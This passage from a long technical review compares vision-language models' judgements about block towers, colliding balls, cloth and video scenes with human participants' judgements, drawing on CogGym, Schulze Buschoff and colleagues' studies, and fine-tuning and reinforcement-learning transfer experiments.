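|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Pictures | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Videos | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Even between two halves of one group, the distance is above 0, because it can't be negative and chance differences always add to it. On text and pictures, the best models predict much of the spread in people's answers, but on videos the best model is barely better than the baseline, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.35, is worse.

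A model whose answers correlate well with participant averages doesn't necessarily have the best distribution score. For pictures, the model with the best distribution score (0.15) had an R² of only 0.34 with the averages, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a distribution score of 0.17 and an R² of 0.58. The difference in distribution score is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but the difference in R² is not.

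The results are much worse if the distribution comes from asking the model the same question repeatedly. GPT-5.2's answers to an item varied 72% as much as people's did, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%, Gemma 4's 14% and Claude Opus's 10%. For Gemini, using ten repeated runs instead of its predicted distribution raised the median distance from people's answers from 0.11 to 0.29 on text, 0.14 to 0.29 on pictures and 0.23 to 0.34 on videos. The repeated runs did about as badly as treating all answers as equally likely. A model can therefore predict that people will disagree and still give nearly the same answer every time it is asked.

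When a model's answers do vary, the reason may be unrelated to why people disagree. One CogGym picture shows pirates walking past a map without picking it up, and asks how much they already knew about the treasure. People's average rating was 82 out of 100. In some runs Gemini described the scene correctly and answered between 80 and 85, and in others it answered between 20 and 30. Averaging these runs would give a rating between the two ranges, which Gemini never gave, so averaging can mislead about models as well as people.

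*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) also found that models' answers varied less than people's, even when they correlated well with the average. It tested text models on a game of guessing a number from a clue, such as placing "early winter" on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100). The best model in most families correlated above 0.9 with the average of 40 people's guesses, but the distributions of the models' and people's guesses differed clearly.

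### The case for averages

Even so, averages are often the right thing to predict, because a single answer depends a lot on chance. Suppose someone runs five mental simulations of a tower, which is within the range that Battaglia and colleagues estimated, and gives the majority result as their answer. If each simulation has a 60% chance of ending in a fall, they will say "fall" about 68% of the time and "stand" the rest, for the same tower and with the same beliefs. No model could predict which answer they will give on a particular occasion, so it would be odd to mark a model down for failing to. Averaging over many people removes most of this chance variation.

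Many theories in psychology also predict only averages. The simulation models of towers and colliding balls, for example, give one number per item and don't predict how participants will differ. Courrieu and colleagues note that very few models simulate differences between participants, and that researchers use most models only to predict each item's average.

Ying and colleagues don't reject all uses of averages, but they want researchers to be clear about whether they are modelling a population or individuals. They recommend comparing distributions for models of a population, and examining patterns of answers across questions for models of individuals.

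For yes-or-no questions about towers, the share of people saying "fall" gives the whole distribution of answers, so only the second recommendation adds anything. The rerun with the photographs provides the data needed to follow it, since 107 people answered the same 100 questions. If some of them judged by height and others by overhang, as in the invented example, answers would correlate strongly within each group and weakly between the groups. The formulas for r(n) and the ceiling use only the mean correlation between participants, which would not reveal this pattern.

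## How closely do vision-language models match people?

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested Fuyu, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter V2, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, and none came close to matching people on towers, blocks or colliding balls. These results, published in January 2025, are now dated, but researchers still cite them. In February 2026, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* cited them for the general claim that vision-language models don't fit human behaviour well.

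The table gives the best model for each question. The R² columns show how well the model's answers, or the participant average, predict individual people's answers. The last column gives a rough estimate of the model's correlation with the participant average, calculated by dividing the model's R² by the participant average's R² and taking the square root.

| Question | Best model | Model's R² | People's R² | Rough correlation with the average |
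|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tower stable? | GPT-4V | 0.066 | 0.354 | 0.43 |
| How responsible is the block? | GPT-4V | 0.027 | 0.268 | 0.32 |
| Did ball B go through the gate? | Fuyu | 0.067 | 0.556 | 0.35 |
| Would B have gone through without A? | Fuyu | 0.185 | 0.698 | 0.51 |

There is better evidence that GPT-4V's answers about the towers followed people's than that it could tell which towers would fall. Its accuracy was slightly above chance (one-sided p = 0.028), but if all five models had been guessing, there would still have been about a 13% chance of at least one doing this well. The correlation between its answers and people's was 0.43 over 100 photographs, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.58, which is well above zero. GPT-4V's answers apparently depended on some of the features that make a tower look unstable to people. None of the other models' answers were related to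 people's.

GPT-4V and Fuyu looked better when asked how many blocks would fall. Their errors were smaller than the baseline's and close to people's. But a model could probably have beaten the baseline just by giving small numbers, because the baseline always guessed half the blocks in the picture. Those guesses were between 3 and 9.5, while the true answers ranged from zero to eight and could be zero even for a large heap.

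The models did worse on the responsibility ratings. GPT-4V was the only model whose ratings varied at all, and their correlation with people's ratings was 0.32 over 42 pictures, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The average height of the blocks alone matched people's ratings better, with a correlation of 0.71.

### A small model in the lead

Fuyu had the highest score on both questions about the balls, with only 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Schulze Buschoff and colleagues give estimates of 1.7 trillion for GPT-4V and 2 trillion for Claude 3 Opus. They took Fuyu's result as evidence that a small model can sometimes do as well as a very large one.

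On the counterfactual question, Fuyu's only serious competitor was Claude 3. GPT-4V answered 100 every time and LLaMA-Adapter V2 gave no valid answers, so neither has a correlation with people's answers. Otter's correlation was negative.

The small number of items also makes the result uncertain. A correlation of 0.51 over 18 items has an interval from about 0.06 to 0.79. The study's own interval for Fuyu's regression coefficient (0.28 to 0.57) is narrower and further from zero, but probably only because it counts 234 individual answers about the same 18 diagrams. With eight sets of random answers, one for each usable combination of model and question, the chance of at least one reaching 0.51 would be about 11%. Fuyu may have responded to something in the diagrams that people also respond to, but its lead over GPT-4V is very little evidence about the value of model size.

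Claude 3's negative score on the outcome question also calls for caution. Its R² was 0.076, with a regression coefficient of −0.22, which converts to a correlation of about −0.37 with the participant average. With 18 clips, the interval for that correlation is about −0.71 to 0.12.

The design of the question also makes a negative correlation more likely. The statement to rate always matched what ball B had done, so it was roughly true in every clip, and people's ratings differed mainly because some balls only just missed or only just went in. A model that identified the outcome correctly but did not account for how close it was would have given every statement a high rating. Slightly lower ratings on a few clips that people rated highly would then be enough to make the correlation negative.

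### CogGym

For CogGym, published in September 2026, Wu and colleagues ran 50 models on 258 experiments from 100 papers. Of these experiments, 91 used text, 82 used pictures and 85 used video. The models came out between April 2024 and April 2026.

These R² values concern participant averages, so they are not on the same scale as those in the 2025 study. A dash means the model has no score.

| | Text | Pictures | Video |
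|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| Qwen3.5 Flash 35B | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.30 | – |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Another group of people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best in every column. In 94% of the experiments with enough individual data to compare, its answers matched the participant averages less closely than one half of the participants matched the other half.

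The larger models differ from one another much more on pictures than on text. GPT-4o scored about the same as GPT-5.2 on text but far lower on pictures. Grok 4.3 is a more extreme case, with the best text score of any model (0.60) but only 0.19 on pictures in the experiments with reliable human data. A model can evidently match people's judgements well when a situation is described in words and still do badly when it is shown in an image. However, the text and picture experiments ask about different things, so the gap between the scores isn't purely due to vision.

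In the 15 experiments that Wu and colleagues reran, Gemini's answers had a mean R² of only 0.62 with the original averages, compared with 0.84 for the new participants. So most of the variation that Gemini fails to predict is a repeatable pattern in people's answers, rather than noise or the result of errors in converting the old experiments. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 also tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, so Wu and colleagues conclude that switching to another company's model is unlikely to close the gap.

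The video score of 0.43 is hard to reconcile with another result from Wu and colleagues. On the 62 video experiments with enough individual human data to estimate reliability, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.23. For both figures to be right, it would need an average R² of about 0.97 on the other 23, higher than one group of people usually achieves in predicting another. Some of the text scores don't fit together either. Qwen3.5 Flash scored 0.49 on all 91 text experiments and 0.57 on 80 of them, which would require a negative average R² on the remaining 11 unless some of its scores are missing. The two sets of scores may come from different versions of the data or the scoring. The human figure of 0.92 for video comes from the experiments with individual data, so it is fairer to compare it with 0.23. With either score, the best model matches people much less closely on video than on pictures.

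Only Gemini and Qwen models have video scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that the low results may come from poor visual perception, long videos straining the models' input capacity, or failure to track people and objects as the scene changes.

### Physics and causation in CogGym

Wu and colleagues used keywords from the original papers to sort the experiments into five topics: theory of mind (what people think others believe and want), causal reasoning, moral judgement, language, and physical reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, with a mean R² of 0.33 for pictures and 0.24 for video. A mean R² of 0.33 means the average correlation was at most 0.57.

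For comparison, the psychologists' simulation models of towers, balls and heaps reached correlations of about 0.79 to 0.92, or an R² of 0.62 to 0.85. Those models have an advantage because they start from the objects' exact positions, while Gemini has to work from the image. Still, a general model would have to score at least about twice as high as Gemini to explain people's physical judgements as well as a purpose-built simulation does.

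The causal results appear only in a chart of medians, without numbers in the text, so one can say only that Gemini's fit was better on causation than on physical reasoning. The two topics also overlap. An experiment on whether one ball caused another to go through a gate is about both causation and physics, and its authors' choice of keywords could decide which topic it is counted under.

Within a single topic, Gemini fitted some experiments almost perfectly and others hardly better than chance. Its fit could also differ greatly between experiments from the same paper. The topic average of 0.33 is therefore a poor prediction of how Gemini would do on any particular set of block towers.

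One of the worst failures concerned cloth. People saw an object with a cloth draped over it and had to say which of two uncovered objects it was, which they can do by imagining how a cloth would settle on each one. In one trial, 97% of 29 people correctly picked a bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 picked a table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine. Gemini's explanation was that the draped outline "perfectly matches the structure of the table". The models had apparently compared the outline of the cloth directly with the shape of the table. Wu and colleagues looked for trials on which the models contradicted a clear human majority, so this one isn't typical, but it shows three strong models making the same mistake that very few people made.

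One proposed explanation for the low physics scores is that the scenes are hard for the models to read. The physics experiments often show continuous, cluttered scenes, whereas many of the other experiments use simple grids or still images, which are easier to read. The models could have trouble both reading the scenes and reasoning about physics, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

Models appear to have improved since the 2025 study, though this is only a rough comparison. Converted to CogGym's scale, the R² of the best model for each of the four questions in the first table averages about 0.17, half of Gemini's 0.33 for physical pictures. The experiments differ, and picking the best model separately for each question raises the older models' average.

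A closer comparison may be possible for one counterfactual question. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed the models 24 pictures in which a blue agent moves boxes to help or hinder a red agent trying to reach a star, and asked whether the red agent would have succeeded without the blue one. GPT-4V and Claude 3 had R² values of 0.025 and 0.032 (about 0.04 and 0.05 on CogGym's scale), compared with 0.688 for people. The pictures came from a 2023 paper by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg. CogGym includes a video experiment listed as "Wu (2023)", probably from the same paper, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.90, higher than the 0.81 for a new group of participants. The question may have been different, and Gemini saw the movement instead of a still. But if the experiments are related, models have gone from almost no match with people to a very close one on this kind of scene, while their match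 on physical scenes remains much weaker.

### Bigger models or newer ones?

Among models with published sizes, bigger ones match people better. The correlation between R² and the logarithm of model size was about 0.8 for text and video and slightly lower for pictures. On pictures, for example, the Qwen3.5 versions with 2, 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters scored 0.08, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.39.

Newer models also tend to be bigger, so Wu and colleagues used a regression to separate the two:

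y = β_size × log₁₀(number of parameters) + β_time × release date + error

Here y is a model's average R². The coefficient for size was clearly positive for text, pictures and video. After controlling for size, release date had no significant effect for text (0.010 a year) or pictures (0.043 a year). It had a small but significant effect for video (0.026 a year), which may be specific to Qwen models, since they are the only open models with video scores.

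A finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with a fair amount of progress on pictures. The reported p-value of 0.205 implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.11 for the yearly gain. A gain of 0.1 a year would be substantial, given that the best model scores 0.58. Two Qwen models of similar size differ by even more. Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.26 on pictures, and the later Qwen3.5 Flash, with 35 billion parameters, scored 0.39.

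The regression covers only models whose weights anyone can download, because companies like OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their closed models. The scores of OpenAI's models on pictures rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.47 for GPT-5.2, while their text scores stayed at about 0.5. GPT-5 mini, which is presumably much smaller than GPT-5.2, also scored 0.47 on pictures, so something other than size seems to have helped, such as better training on images.

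*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) also finds that small versions of a model are consistently less accurate than large ones on causal questions about physical scenes. It finds open and closed models about level, whereas in CogGym's picture experiments the best closed model is well ahead of Qwen3.5 Flash. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies measure different things on different questions.

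Training models on human answers might also improve the match. CogGym includes one such model, Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. It scored 0.42 on text, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.48.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Wu and colleagues left it on wherever it was available, so CogGym doesn't compare the same model with and without it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no such mode, did slightly better than GPT-5 mini on text and much worse on pictures, but these models differ in many other ways, so the gaps may not be due to the mode.

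There are direct comparisons of accuracy. In *ViSTR-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models short videos with two possible answers each, and ran some models with thinking both off and on. One task has 117 videos in which someone removes a block from a Jenga tower, and the model has to predict whether the tower stays up. Another task has 83 videos, and the model has to say whether removing one stick from a pile will disturb the others, which is close to the question in *Mental Jenga*.

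| | Jenga tower | Pile of sticks | All 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, thinking off | 46.2% | 45.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking on | 67.5% | 47.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 34.2% | 38.6% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 48.7% | 44.6% | 53.4% |
| Always the more common answer | 65.0% | 54.2% | 57.9% |

Scores on the Jenga towers rise from 46% to 67%, but always giving the more common answer would score 65% (bottom row). With 117 videos, GPT-5.4's 67.5% is not statistically different from that baseline.

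Claude's 34.2% amounts to 40 correct answers, one fewer than it would have got by always giving the less common answer. The simplest explanation is that, without thinking, Claude strongly favoured that answer. Thinking may have changed how often the models answered "stable" more than it improved their judgement of individual towers. Testing this would require separate accuracy figures for stable and unstable towers. For the sticks, GPT-5.4 was near chance in both modes.

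Longer reasoning could lower a model's match with people by correcting errors that people make in their quick judgements, or raise it by helping the model understand the scene. Running the same model on the picture experiments in CogGym with thinking off and on would test whether thinking brings its answers closer to people's.

### Slower progress than in mathematics and coding

Wu and colleagues compared the trend in CogGym with the same models' scores on three well-known tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Over the two years, scores on these tests rose steeply and came close to the maximum, while the models' match with people rose slowly and stayed far from the human level.

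They suggest that training explains the difference. A computer can check a mathematical answer or test a program by running it, so developers can generate many practice problems and reward correct answers. Developers have no such automatic check for how much blame someone deserves, or for what the average person would say about it.

This fits moral judgements better than block towers, where a simulator can generate as many correct answers as needed. But a model that judged all of Battaglia and colleagues' towers correctly would have an R² of only about 0.41 with people's ratings. Training a model to judge towers correctly can therefore bring it closer to people's ratings at first, but can't make it match them fully.

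Comparing the slopes is also less exact than it looks on a chart. The tests are scored by correct answers and CogGym by a squared correlation, so equal distances on the two scales don't mean equal improvements. If a model's correlation with people rises from 0.3 to 0.4, its R² goes up by 0.07, but a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A safer conclusion is that models have little room left to improve on those three tests and plenty in CogGym.

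The overall trend depended on which experiments and models were included. Wu and colleagues described progress as "largely stagnated" on an earlier web page about the project, which covered 320 experiments and 35 models. Most models scored between 0.23 and 0.33, while human reliability was 0.85. The published paper covers fewer experiments and more models, and reports a clear rise.

### Newer models and accuracy on video

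CogGym includes no models released after April 2026, and current models may well do better than its best scores. Much of the evidence on newer models measures accuracy rather than agreement with people's judgements. *TriPhysBench* (November 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on physics problems based on videos. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best overall score for correct answers, 0.50 out of 1, but GPT-5.5 did better on problems that required measuring something in the video.

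People can be much more accurate than models. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about real videos. The questions concern how things move, such as where a golf ball ends up relative to a particular person, and what people are trying to do. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 57% right. Eleven annotators averaged 91%, with scores from 85% to 95%. The leading models tested date from 2025.

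When people are nearly always right, a model with low accuracy can't match them closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 43% of the video questions and the average annotator on 9%, so their answers must have differed on at least a third of the questions. People were right on only about 66% of the tower photographs, so a model with 57% accuracy there could share many of their mistakes and agree with them on most photographs.

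The human score may be slightly too high. Gu and colleagues took it from the answers annotators gave while the benchmark was being built, before the correct answers were agreed on. If the same annotators then settled the answer key, their scores partly measure how well they agreed with one another. That wouldn't explain a gap of 33 percentage points, though.

Gu and colleagues also tested how much of the gap comes from errors in perception. For 200 of the questions, they added a simpler question about something in the same frames that a model would have to recognise before answering the original. Six of the seven models answered 70% to 86% of the simpler questions correctly but scored 32 to 51 percentage points lower on the original ones, so recognising the relevant object was usually not their main obstacle. The seventh model, the small Qwen3-VL-2B, answered only about 40% of each set correctly.

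They then classified 300 wrong answers. The largest group, 29%, came from losing track of what was where and when. Another 24% were mistakes about perspective, such as confusing the camera's left with a person's left. Wrong physical predictions made up 14%. A low score on a benchmark about physical dynamics can come mostly from errors that have little to do with predicting what objects will do. The same may be true of a low correlation with people on CogGym's videos.

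Counterfactual questions are also difficult by this standard. In *DMC-CF* (2026), the strongest closed models scored only about 50% on questions that change several things about a scene at once, though models did better on simpler ones. The counterfactual questions in the ball and block experiments change only one thing.

People aren't always more accurate than models. In *QuantiPhy* (2025), both gave numerical estimates of physical quantities, and the average person scored no higher than the models. The best people scored higher than the models, at about 0.72 (higher is better). People may be poor at putting numbers on physical quantities that they can judge well enough in other ways.

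## Does a match carry over to new towers, real photographs and new questions?

Someone who can judge whether a stack of three cubes will fall can use the same ability to judge a stack of six or a photograph of wooden blocks, or to work out whether a stack would stand with one block removed. Training a vision-language model on pictures of towers can raise its agreement with people on similar pictures, but what it learns may work only on those pictures. Researchers can check this by testing the trained model on other pictures and questions.

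People's ability doesn't carry over perfectly to new cases, so a model can resemble them without being equally accurate everywhere. On Cubeworld's computer-drawn towers, for example, people were less accurate with tall towers than with short ones. A model that got worse in the same way on the same towers would still match people.

### Training on towers, testing elsewhere

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues ran this test with two small open models, the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. Before fine-tuning, both answered at about chance on Cubeworld's towers and pyramids. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 pictures each of one type of structure: short towers (2 to 4 blocks), tall towers (5 to 7), small pyramids (3 or 6) or large pyramids (10 or 15). They trained most copies on the simulator's outcomes, and one set on people's answers to the short towers.

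The training left the original weights alone and added a small correction to them. If a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

Wx + L₁L₂x

and only L₁ and L₂ change during training. L₁ has just 16 columns and L₂ just 16 rows. If W had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would contain 16 million numbers, and L₁ and L₂ together would contain 128,000, less than 1% as many.

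Changing the number of blocks reduced accuracy only moderately. The 7B copies trained on short towers judged 68% to 83% of new short towers correctly, depending on the height. They became less accurate as towers grew taller but remained more accurate than the untrained model. Copies trained on tall towers were no better at judging tall towers than copies trained on short towers, probably because tall towers are harder to learn from. Copies trained on pyramids were about equally accurate across most sizes.

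The table shows the 7B model's mean kappa (agreement corrected for chance) with individual participants. The last row is an added estimate for a judge who is always right, using the more common version of Cohen's kappa. When half the scenes are stable and half are unstable, this estimate equals twice people's accuracy minus 1.

| What the model learned from | Cubeworld towers | Photographs of towers | Cubeworld pyramids |
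|---|---|---|---|
| Physical truth, short towers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Human answers, short towers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Physical truth, small pyramids | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| Always right (estimate) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

If the researchers used the common version of kappa, correct answers alone could explain much of the agreement after training on physical truth. A model that judged 75% of the towers correctly, with mistakes unrelated to people's, would have a kappa of (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 0.26 = 0.13. One that judged 90% of the pyramids correctly, again with unrelated mistakes, would have 0.35. The actual scores of 0.17 and 0.42 are only slightly higher, and the pyramid score may be higher than the tower score mainly because pyramids are easier for both people and the model. Under the formula printed in the paper, unrelated mistakes would give a kappa of 0, so the same scores would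 mean that the model shares a fair number of people's mistakes.

After training on human answers, the model reached a kappa of 0.35. A judge who knew every outcome would score lower under either version of kappa, so the model must have learned some of people's mistakes.

### The photographs

The advantage of training on human answers is larger on the photographs, where the kappa is 0.31, compared with 0.10 after training on physical truth. With only 100 photographs, each kappa has a margin of error of very roughly 0.1, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

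The kappa of 0.31 is low partly because people don't agree closely with one another either. The paper shows the agreement between people only as bars in a chart, without numbers, but it can be estimated roughly from the earlier study of five models, in which people's answers to these photographs correlated with one another at about 0.34. If people say "stable" about half the time, the kappa between two people is also about 0.34. By this estimate, the model trained on human answers agrees with a person on the photographs almost as well as another person does. A model that sided with the majority on every photograph would probably score higher, at 0.4 to 0.5.

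The models trained on physical truth were also inaccurate on the photographs. The 7B model trained on short towers was above chance only for four-block towers, although it was trained on the same heights the photographs show, two to four blocks. Models trained on Cubeworld scored below chance for some heights. If the 100 photographs are split about evenly among the three heights, guessing would often score anywhere from 33% to 67% on one height, so a single low score could be bad luck.

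The study doesn't establish why human answers helped more. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that models may have relied on features that predict the answer in one set of pictures but not in others. Training on the simulator's outcomes rewards the use of any such feature, including details of the drawings that people wouldn't notice. Training on human answers rewards only the use of features people respond to, such as a visible lean, which can also appear in a photograph. This would explain the result, but testing it would require changing the features of the drawings one at a time.

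### Learning from answers that are often wrong

The human answers used for training matched the simulator on only 63.5% of the towers. Even so, the model trained on them became much better at judging which towers would fall, including towers of heights it hadn't seen in training. It was only slightly less accurate than the model trained on the simulator's answers.

This is possible because each picture had a single answer from one person, and the model saw thousands of similar pictures that other people had answered. Suppose a share q of the people who see a certain kind of tower say "fall". If the model gives "fall" a probability of p for all such towers, its average training loss is

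−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. The model does best by learning the share of people who say "fall" to towers of that kind. No training picture came with a participant average, but single answers from many people push the model towards one.

A model can become more accurate than the people it learns from and still pick up their mistakes. Its final answer is whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher probability, so it can be right whenever most people are. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of tower, and 72% of people are right about each of the first four but only 30% are right about the fifth. The training answers are then 64% correct on average. A model that learned the majority answer for each kind would judge 80% of the towers correctly but get the fifth kind wrong, as most people do.

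If the model learned the shares well, its probabilities should follow the participant averages for new towers. The researchers had the human answers needed to check this but reported only kappa.

### A new question about the same blocks

Neither kind of training on towers helped with the pyramids, where the question is what would happen without the red block. In a three-block pyramid, the red block is always one of the two at the bottom. Removing it leaves the top block resting on the other one, so the question becomes whether a two-block tower would stand. The models had trained on two-block towers in the same grey room, but their agreement with people on the pyramids was still about zero. Training on pyramids did not help with towers either.

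The 7B model was large enough to learn both tasks. When the researchers trained it on 5,000 towers and 5,000 pyramids together, it did well on both, with only a small loss on each. The jointly trained models also agreed better with people on the drawn towers and the photographs, and were somewhat more accurate on the photographs. But those that did well on short drawn towers did badly on photographs of two- and three-block towers.

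*Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, limits its negative conclusion to "task-specific" fine-tuning. The preprint's abstract applied it to fine-tuning in general. The narrower wording fits the evidence better, because the joint models did gain something from more varied training. Their success on both tasks isn't transfer, though, since they were trained on both.

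### Learning by moving blocks

Children learn about blocks by stacking them and seeing the stacks fall, rather than from 10,000 labelled pictures. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, members of the same group tested whether a model would gain more general physical intuitions from trial and error than from correct answers.

They trained Qwen3-VL, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, on drawn towers in which one block was out of place. In some pictures the block sat off-centre on top of the tower, and in others it lay on the floor beside it. There were four tasks, and each copy of the model trained on one of them:

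- judge whether a tower with an off-centre top block is stable
- give a number that moves the top block sideways to the middle
- give a number that moves the block on the floor sideways to the middle
- give two numbers that move the block on the floor sideways and up onto the tower

In supervised training, the model learned from the correct answer for each picture. In reinforcement learning, it produced 16 answers to each picture and received a reward for each one. For the sideways tasks, an answer that left the block a distance d from the best position earned 20·exp(−d²) if the tower stood and 2·exp(−d²) − 2 if it didn't. An answer that the software couldn't read earned −5. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

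advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose there were only four answers, with rewards of 20, 15.6, −1.3 and −5. The mean is 7.3 and the standard deviation is 10.7, so the advantages are about 1.2, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. The model becomes more likely to give answers like the first two.

The table shows average scores after 10,000 training steps, with reinforcement learning first and supervised training second. The highest possible score is 1 for judging stability and 20 for the other tasks.

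| Trained on | Judge stability | Move top block | Move floor block sideways | Move floor block sideways and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 0.94 / 0.97 | 10.6 / 12.2 | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.7 / −0.8 |
| Move top block | 0.79 / 0.62 | 20.0 / 20.0 | −0.2 / −0.3 | −0.5 / −0.6 |
| Move floor block sideways | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.0 / −0.1 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 3.7 / −5.0 |
| Move floor block sideways and up | −0.26 / 0.51 | 0.8 / −0.2 | 5.4 / 19.3 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

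Both methods brought the model close to the maximum on the task it had trained on. Models sometimes also improved on other tasks with the same kind of picture. Those that had learned to judge stability got more than half the possible reward for moving the top block, and both tasks depend on how far the block is off-centre. What the models learned mostly didn't transfer to the other kind of picture. A model that could centre the top block almost perfectly got practically no reward for centring the block on the floor, which mainly requires moving a block further.

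Some of the scores are low because the answers were in the wrong format, so they reveal little about the model's understanding of physics. An average of exactly −5 means that none of the model's answers had the required format, presumably because it kept giving one number where the task needed two. The score of −0.26 for judging stability is low for a similar reason, since the software couldn't use 5,770 of the 10,000 answers. Of the rest, 74% were correct, but those pictures may have been easier, so that figure may not hold for the whole set.

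The moving tasks also need very little physics. A model can do them by measuring how far a block is from the middle of the picture, without accounting for what would make it fall. When such a model fails on larger distances, it has failed at measuring. A person who reliably judges towers might also struggle to give the distance as a number between −600 and 600.

The study concludes that trial and error had no reliable advantage, but it reports one result inconsistently. The model that had learned to move the top block by reinforcement learning judged stability with an accuracy of 0.788 according to the tables, but 0.624, the same as for supervised training, according to the running text. If the tables are right, trial and error transferred considerably better than supervised training between these two tasks. The untrained model was already above chance on them, so training does not account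 for all of either figure.

On the 100 photographs, the two models trained to judge drawn towers were right 60% and 59% of the time, a little below people's average. With so few photographs, the interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, which is consistent with either guessing or doing as well as people. The study reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether training brought the models' answers closer to people's, although human answers to these photographs were available.

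### Stability inside the model

The researchers also looked for information about stability in the model's internal activity. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts whether a tower is stable from the numbers that one layer of the model produces. They used 600 pictures of towers with an off-centre top block, and always tested the probe on pictures they hadn't used to fit it. The probe used only the model's processing of the picture, before the model reached the question.

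The probe could easily predict stability from every layer, even in the untrained model, whose own answers were much less accurate. Neither kind of training had much effect on this. Evidently the model's vision kept the relevant information, but the model failed later, when using it to answer. The researchers describe this as competence that doesn't turn into performance.

But their pictures made stability unusually easy to detect. The cubes were all the same size, the camera never moved, and only the top block was off-centre. The top block falls once its centre passes the edge of the block below, which happens at an offset of half a block's width. Seen from the front, it stops covering the middle of the tower at the same offset. A probe could therefore tell a stable tower from an unstable one by checking whether a few pixels along the centre line show a block or the background. The researchers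 acknowledge that a small set of these pixels is enough.

The probe could succeed from a record of which parts of the picture are coloured, so its success doesn't show that the model represents support or balance. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. Applying a probe fitted on the drawings to the photographs would be a stricter test, because the simple pixel rule shouldn't work there. Researchers could also alter the activity that the probe uses and see whether the model's answer changes.

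Another experiment gives better evidence that something useful carried over. The researchers took copies of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that had learned to move the top block through either supervised training or reinforcement learning. They then gave these copies, and the original model without the block training, up to 100 steps of supervised training in judging stability. The original model needed 25 steps to reach chance level, while all the copies that had learned to move the block through supervised training were above it after five. Part of this advantage came from formatting answers correctly, but after 100 steps the original model formatted every answer correctly and was still less accurate. By then the supervised copies had reached 78% to 84%, and the reinforcement learning copies 59% to 75%. The copies had failed to judge stability before this extra training, so a test without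 further training can miss some of what a model has learned.

### Would larger models or broader training do better?

Both studies used small models, light training and a narrow range of tasks, which the researchers list as limitations. The interaction study checked several of these. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B and Gemma-3-12B transferred no better than Qwen3-VL-8B. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B for up to 48,000 steps made transfer worse. Letting it reason before answering didn't help, and neither did leaving its vision component untrained or using even smaller corrections to its weights. The researchers didn't try larger corrections or retrain the whole model.

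They also trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to move the top block. Reinforcement learning didn't transfer to any of the other tasks. Supervised training somewhat improved the model's stability judgements, but neither method transferred to the photographs. A fourfold increase in size therefore made little difference. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, though, and companies train them on far more varied material than one kind of tower.

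The training also involved only limited interaction, because the model gave one answer, received a reward, and never saw what its move had done to the tower. In one variant, the researchers showed the model two earlier moves and their results before asking for a third. The model learned this version well but couldn't then do the task from a single picture, and a model trained on single pictures couldn't do the three-picture version.

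More varied training could plausibly help, but its effects are mixed. Sachdeva (2026) reports in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision Language Models* that training on one visual task can help or interfere with others. In the interaction study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained by reinforcement learning to move the floor block and then to judge towers with an off-centre top block, and it could do both. It still couldn't move the top block, although it had practised giving movement answers and had seen towers with off-centre top blocks.

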